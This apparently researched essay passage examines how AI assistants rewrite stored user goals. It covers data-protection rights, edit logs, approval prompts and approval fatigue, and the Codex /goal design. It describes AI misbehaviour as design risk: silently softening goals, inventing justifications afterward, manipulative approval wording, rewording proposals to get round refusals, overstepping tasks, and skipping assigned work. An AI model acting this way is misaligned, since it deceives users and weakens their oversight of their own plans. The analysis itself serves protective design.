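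This right covers more than a download button may provide. Zaman and Hoque reported that ChatGPT's export no longer seems to include memory entries, but a user who makes an access request should still get them as long as OpenAI holds them. If the company keeps an edit log, the user could probably get that too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank, was entitled to know when and why employees had looked at his records, though generally not their names. By similar reasoning, a user could ask for the dates and purposes of the edits to a goal. But Article 15 covers only what the company has, and it doesn't require the company to create a log.

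It is harder to say whether a softened goal is *inaccurate*. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, given the purposes of the processing, and up to date where necessary. A company could argue that someone who plans to open by autumn 2028 does hope to open around 2028. The user would answer that the note exists to help with the plan, and that an assistant relying on the softened version gives worse help.

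The user has a better argument in Article 16, which lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the exam script of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, under the law that preceded the GDPR. It held that wrong answers don't make a script inaccurate, because the script's purpose is to show what the candidate knew. But the data could be inaccurate if some of the answer sheets were missing, or if the examiner's comments didn't accurately record their assessment. The loss of the user's sentence about bad weeks seems very similar to the loss of an answer sheet.

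Labels would affect whether a challenge succeeds. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a very similar law, considers that an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it, as long as the record makes clear that it's an opinion. "User may be flexible about timing (inferred)" would therefore be hard to challenge, while "User hopes to open around 2028" would be easier because it reads like the user's own position.

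These rights also miss cases where the user has come to accept the rewritten goal. If they have heard "around 2028" for a year and now believe it, the note accurately records what they want, and the duty to keep data up to date even supports it. No court seems to have ruled on a rewritten goal of any kind, and a user who doesn't know about the rewrite has no reason to complain.

### Logs that nobody reads

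A complete log may be too long to use. Suppose an assistant stores 40 statements about a user and rewrites one in ten of them every week. The log would gain 208 entries a year, and perhaps three of them would concern the bakery. Nobody appears to have measured how often people open an assistant's memory history, but it would be unwise to design one assuming they read it.

The software could show only goals in the log and highlight entries where a date, an amount or an instruction has disappeared or the conversation field is empty. It should also compare the current note with the original wording, not only with the previous version. In the earlier drift calculation, the strength of the goal never fell by more than 0.035 in one rewrite but fell by 0.25 in a year, so a user who checked each entry might approve every change. The history would also be more useful if it appeared with the replies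 that the goal influences. ChatGPT already lists sources under some replies, and a suggestion about a pastry course could include a line such as "Based on a goal that changed on 20 November".

The log should stay out of the model's context most of the time. Uddin and colleagues found that assistants often act on outdated memories, so an assistant that read every old version of the bakery note might start planning for spring again.

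### Reasons the model makes up

A model that writes both the note and the explanation can explain a bad edit convincingly. When a paraphrase turns "by autumn" into "around autumn", there may be no reason beyond a likely choice of words, in which case anything in the reason field is invented afterward. Such an explanation can mislead the user even if it isn't a lie. Williams and colleagues' trained models justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and "Updated to match user's current priorities" sounds similarly reassuring. OpenAI recommends that users who want more detail than the summary contains ask ChatGPT, but its explanations can mislead in the same way.

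The model should write as little of the edit log as possible. Ordinary software can record the old and new text, the date and the process that made the change, and store them where the model has no permission to write. The model would supply only the reason for the change and a quotation from the conversation it relied on. The software can then search the chat for that quotation and mark the entry as unsupported if the words aren't there. This wouldn't catch a real quotation that the model misread, such as a remark the user made on a gloomy evening, but the user could judge that by reading it.

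### Deleting a goal and its history

An edit log that keeps every version of a goal, including the user's exact words, conflicts with a user's wish to delete things. Some goals are very private, such as stopping drinking or leaving a marriage. CJR reports that 28% of the 2,050 memories Dash and colleagues studied included information that the GDPR classes as sensitive.

An edit log would add another place where a deleted goal could remain, and deletion is already complicated. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. CJR describes a July 2025 test by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which systems sometimes deleted memories on request and at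 other times could bring deleted ones back.

Anthropic's memory for agents offers a compromise called redaction, which removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the memory and when. If the bakery user redacted the January entry, the log would still show that a model created a note on 9 January and changed it on two later dates, but not what the note first contained. The current version can't be redacted until a new one replaces it or the memory is deleted.

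Redaction protects the user's privacy but interferes with the comparison the log was meant to allow, and only the user can decide which matters more. Users face the same choice when they delete the chat that contains the original sentences, so the software could show them those sentences first and ask whether to keep them.

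## Asking users to approve changes to their goals

An edit log helps only users who open it, and by then the assistant may have acted on the new wording for weeks. Asking for approval should be a stronger safeguard, because the user sees the change before it takes effect. But people who get many such questions stop reading them, and a slanted question can lead users to approve a change they would otherwise have refused.

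### Four levels of control

The table lists the options from least user control to most.

| What the assistant does | Bakery example | If the user ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the note silently | It corrects "bakrey" to "bakery". | The new text stands. |
| Changes the note and tells the user | It adds "I've moved your opening date to autumn 2028" to its reply. | The new text stands. |
| Proposes a change and waits | It asks whether the user would now accept three years of lower income. | The old text stands. |
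| Leaves all rewording to the user | It can quote the three original sentences but can't edit them. | The old text stands. |

Many users will ignore the message, so the right-hand column matters a lot. A notice works better when the user has just announced the change. Someone who typed "it'll have to be autumn 2028" has already decided, and an assistant that waited for confirmation might go on planning for spring. When the assistant has inferred the change, a proposal is better because the user's own words stay in place until the user replaces them.

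Letting only the user reword a goal, as with the pinned entries some ChatGPT users requested, protects best against drift. But the text goes out of date unless the user edits it.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times C > c$$

Here p is the chance that the rewrite makes a material change the user hasn't decided on, C is the harm that mistake would do to the user, and c is the burden of interrupting them.

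As an example with assumed numbers, suppose a mistake would waste 60 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 15 seconds. If a rewrite has a 5% chance of being such a mistake, asking prevents an average loss of 3 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If a spelling fix has a 0.1% chance, asking prevents an average loss of 3.6 seconds, so the assistant should make the fix without asking. Asking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 240.

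An hour is a low estimate of the time a mistake would waste, since an agent may pursue a goal for months. If it would waste 40 hours, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 9,600, and the rule would justify asking about almost every edit. The rule is wrong there because it counts each question as a separate 15 seconds. Each question also leaves the user with less attention for the next, so c rises with the number of questions.

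The bigger problem is that the model doing the rewriting usually also estimates p. If it replaced "by autumn 2028" with "around 2028" because it treated the two as equivalent, it will rate the chance of a material change as very low. It will then ask the user only about the changes it detected. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues' prototype, described below, has the same weakness, because the AI decides whether a change is big enough to need clarification.

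Ordinary software can correct some of this by setting p high for any edit it would flag in the log, such as one that drops a date. A separate model given only the old and new texts could catch more, though it may well treat many of the same phrases as equivalent.

### Disagreement over what counts as a changed meaning

People also disagree about when a rewrite has changed the meaning. The best evidence comes from *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), in which a model rewrote scientific claims. It made some claims more cautious and others more impressive to reviewers, and in some it inserted only a single word. Every prompt told the model not to change the facts.

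Four language-technology researchers, all co-authors of the paper, then compared the originals and rewrites side by side, with the changed words highlighted. In 81.8% of their 391 judgments, they found that the rewrite kept the original meaning. In almost one in five, they thought the model had changed the facts, despite instructions to preserve them.

The annotators often disagreed about which rewrites changed the meaning. Two people judged each of 109 claims and gave different answers for 23 of them. The published percentages imply that both saw a changed meaning in only 7. One annotator flagged 4.7% of the rewrites they judged and another flagged 32.7%, although part of that gap may be because they judged different claims.

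The annotators found that the meaning had survived in 78.1% of judgments on cautious rewrites. This figure is probably too high, because the sample left out rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or comparison, as in "around 2028", and those made up 26.3% of the cautious ones.

The annotation guidelines include a test that would work for parts of a goal. They told annotators who couldn't decide to imagine evidence that would support one version of the claim but not the other. For the bakery goal, the equivalent is an outcome that would satisfy one version but not the other. Opening in February 2029 might count as "around 2028", but it would miss "by autumn 2028".

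The test misses changes in how committed the user is to a goal. The guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same factual claim, and by that standard "wants" and "hopes" would match too. But an assistant may push much less for something the user only hopes for, which would make changing "wants" to "hopes" a material change to the goal.

### How people merge new information into a record of their intent

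*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of approving changes to a memory. It examines how people add new information that conflicts with something already in an "intent specification", a written record of what someone wants from an AI, such as an assistant's memory or a coding agent's rules.

Their tool displays the record as a list of short items. The user types the new information and chooses one of three buttons:

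- "Check for Conflicts" only highlights items that may clash with it, in red for a direct conflict and pink for an ambiguous one.
- "Make Change" also lets the model propose rewrites, though it may leave some highlighted items for the user to handle.
- "Add Info" adds the new item without checking for conflicts.

The user can see the model's reason for each highlight, then edit, revert or delete items one by one. Proposed changes become final only when the user clicks to approve them.

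In one of the paper's examples, the record describes the finances of a South Korean student who has just become enthusiastic about cryptocurrency. Warren Buffett has called cryptocurrency "rat poison squared", so the tool highlights a note that the student likes his investment strategies. When the user asks for a fix, the model proposes a softened version of the note. But a person can buy cryptocurrency and still admire Buffett, so a system that made this change without telling the user might have made an accurate note less accurate.

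The study's twelve participants all used generative AI at least weekly. Each used both this tool and ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which ChatGPT changes a document on request. They worked on 30-item lists, either the student's financial memory or the design of a game set on Mars, and added three new pieces of information one at a time.

Half the participants always began with "Check for Conflicts", and all but one of those six then made only local edits. Five others started with "Make Change" and reviewed the results. With Canvas, eight people mostly asked ChatGPT to edit the whole document. On average, participants triggered 4 individual edits per task with the new tool and 0.65 with Canvas. Nine said it gave them more control. They were slower with it, at 5 minutes 41 seconds against 4 minutes 7 seconds, but didn't report a significantly higher workload. (With 12 people, the study could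 easily have missed a moderate difference.)

Less encouragingly, some participants didn't check text that the tools hadn't flagged. Canvas detected no conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without further checks. Five people using the new tool skipped text it hadn't highlighted. Yet eight of the 12 participants had said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without checking them. Vaithilingam and colleagues had expected something like this from their pilot studies, where users regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic and a false alarm as easy to dismiss, so they had tuned the new tool to flag too much.

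This is good evidence that people like to see what a change would affect before it happens, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. The researchers counted a task as complete if the participant finished in time, and did not score the final lists. The lists also described a fictional student and a game, so participants had no plans of their own at stake. Pilot users said they would trust an AI less to make direct changes to information they were invested in, which suggests that people would want more say over a two-year plan than over a list of favourite restaurants.

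In the bakery example, the assistant could respond to the lost lease by highlighting the spring deadline and leaving the rest of the goal unchanged. If the rewrite also dropped the sentence about bad weeks, the assistant would have to highlight that too, because otherwise the user would probably look only at the highlighted date.

### Approving without reading

Measured approval rates come mainly from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

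Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled test, researchers replaced one prompt for each of 1,053 paid testers with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the drop over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

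*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports higher vigilance, but participants in its human-in-the-loop condition still approved 96 of the 238 prompts (40.3%) in which an agent was overstepping its task.

People also approve things because the prompt gives them little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. "Update your bakery goal?" has the same fault, because the user has to open the note to find out what they are agreeing to.

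*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An assistant that stopped asking because of 50 quick approvals would be making this mistake.

This changes the rule for when to ask, because a question helps only if the user catches the mistake. Its value is p × C multiplied by the chance that they do. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would waste 60 minutes, a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves about 24 seconds on average, which is more than the 15 seconds the question takes. A user who catches 5% of mistakes saves only 9 seconds, so the question isn't worth asking.

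Suppose an assistant asks the user to approve every change. The earlier example of 40 stored statements had 208 changes a year. If 5% of them are material changes the user doesn't want, that is about 10 a year. A user who reads one prompt in five will catch about 2 of these and approve the other 8 without reading them. Those 8 are worse than silent rewrites, because the record lists them as approved and later consolidations may treat them as confirmed.

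If the assistant asked about only the 20 most suspicious changes, and those included 8 of the 10 bad ones, a user who read them all would let 2 bad changes through, and a user who read half of them would let through 6. Claude Code's users seem to give more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may also be wrong more often, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

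### How the request can steer the answer

Even a user who reads the request may be influenced by how it is put. Suppose that in December 2027 the bakery user types, "The bank wants a bigger deposit. I don't see how I'll make autumn." The assistant has good reason to ask, because the user might mean a later date, a cheaper shop or just frustration. Here is a poor request:

> Money worries are stressful! Let's make your goal more manageable. New goal: "User hopes to open a bakery when finances allow." **[Yes, update]** [Ask me later]

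The request presents the user's goal as the problem and calls a weaker goal "manageable". It shows only the new text, so the user can judge whether that text sounds reasonable but can't see that it leaves out the two years of lower income and the sentence about bad weeks. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people would accept the new text as their own. The highlighted button makes the change and the alternative only postpones the question, so the user can't refuse. The request also arrives while the user is upset about the bank.

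A better request might look like this:

> On 9 January you wrote: "Open my own bakery by spring 2028. I accept two years of lower income. Don't let me talk myself out of it after a bad week."
>
> On 3 July you moved the opening to autumn 2028. Today you wrote: "I don't see how I'll make autumn."
>
> Do you want to change the date?
>
> [Keep autumn 2028] [Change it to: ____] [Ask me in two weeks]
>
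> Your goal stays as it is unless you change it.

This request takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. The only text the model could get wrong is the line about July, which the user can check against their own message. The request covers only one part of the goal, so approving a new date can't also remove the income clause. The default is the user's last stated plan. The request is still not perfectly neutral, because quoting the January sentences may make the user feel bound by them.

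An assistant should also not be able to get around a refusal by rewording its proposal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interviewee refused several permission requests and the agent tried another approach, which left the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the boundary. An assistant could do the same with a goal by proposing "around 2028" in March, "ideally 2028" in April and "2028 or later" in May. If a user refuses each unwanted change 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such proposals gets approved. The software should store each refusal with the goal and allow a similar proposal only when the user has said something new.

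### An earlier instruction against a later yes

A user who tells an assistant "Don't let me talk myself out of it after a bad week" is asking it to distrust some of their future approvals. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. If the user has a bad week, tells the assistant to delete the bakery goal, and confirms when asked, that confirmation is one of the approvals they asked the assistant to distrust.

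The argument for following the earlier instruction is that the user foresaw this situation and knows their own moods better than the assistant does. If any later "yes" can override the instruction, it has no effect in the only situation it was written for. A second click on the same evening adds almost no information, because the user is still in the same mood.

On the other hand, the user has to live with the result, and they know things they didn't know in January, such as what a lease costs. They asked for help sticking to the plan through a bad week, which is much less than asking never to be allowed to stop. If the assistant decides what counts as a bad week, it can dismiss any objection to the plan as a passing mood, which is an alarming power to give to software.

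Rules that people write in advance can also work badly. In the overreach experiment, a first randomized sample of 94 people included 16 who wrote permission policies for the agent. Their setup blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop condition, with a wide margin of error (about 10 to 40 points). Those rules covered an agent's actions, not the user's moods, but the result suggests that it is hard to anticipate the cases that matter.

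The most defensible compromise is probably a delay that the user agrees to in January. On the bad evening, the assistant would save the doubt as a dated note, leave the goal unchanged, and ask again two weeks later, showing the original sentences. If the user still wanted to drop the bakery, the assistant would delete the goal without arguing. If a quarter of the user's weeks are bad, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the second question will also come in a bad week, or somewhat more if bad weeks come in runs.

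The delay should apply only to the stored goal. If the user tells an agent to stop contacting landlords, it should stop at once, even if that conflicts with the goal they wrote in January, because stopping leaves the plan intact, while carrying on could commit them to a lease. Some decisions also can't wait two weeks. If the deposit is due the next morning, the user has to decide that evening whether to keep the goal, since leaving it in place is also a choice.

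### Letting the model finish a goal but not reword it

Software can avoid many approval questions by letting the model work on a goal and report progress but not change the goal's text. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works largely this way.

Codex gained its goals feature in April 2026, according to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026). The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or runs out of its token budget. OpenAI explains in its documentation that the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, so softening the text would also lower the standard for finishing.

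The model has three tools, which let it read the goal, create one only if none exists, and update its status. In the first version, the only status it could set was "complete", according to patleeman's *Codex /goal Implementation* (2026), a summary of the code. A later walkthrough of the source code on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, found that the update tool accepts "complete" or "blocked" and has no field for changing the goal's wording. The user can edit the text, and the software then tells the model that the new version replaces the old one.

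The software stores the goal in a database and gives it to the model again on each automatic continuation, so the text survives compaction, which Summer Yue blamed for the loss of her instruction to the email agent. The accompanying prompt includes an instruction not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task". The "blocked" status is useful because it lets an agent that can't succeed report that truthfully instead of substituting another goal. The model may use it only after the same obstacle has recurred for at least three consecutive turns.

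This division still leaves the model some influence. When a user asks it in ordinary conversation to set a goal, the model can write the first wording and may leave something out. It can also declare a goal complete too early. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, handles completion differently in its coding agent. According to LangChain's *update_goal*, a goal is complete only after it passes a separate grading step, and the model can only attach evidence or report that it is blocked. Creating, clearing and replacing goals are "user-controlled".

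Keeping a goal's wording fixed also doesn't guarantee that the model does the work. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tends to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it. The security company built a tool that tracks which lines Codex has read, and it rewrites its prompts to rule out each new shortcut. These rewrites come from the goal's owner and make the goal more exact.

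People announce changes to their lives in conversation and rarely edit a settings page, so a personal assistant would also need a way to propose changes to a goal. The model could write its proposed wording into a separate field, and the software would copy it into the goal only when the user pressed a button next to the old and new texts. A vague "sure, sounds good" in the chat would not change the goal. The model could still record the lost lease immediately as a dated note and stop planning for spring, while the goal stayed the same until the user approved the new wording.
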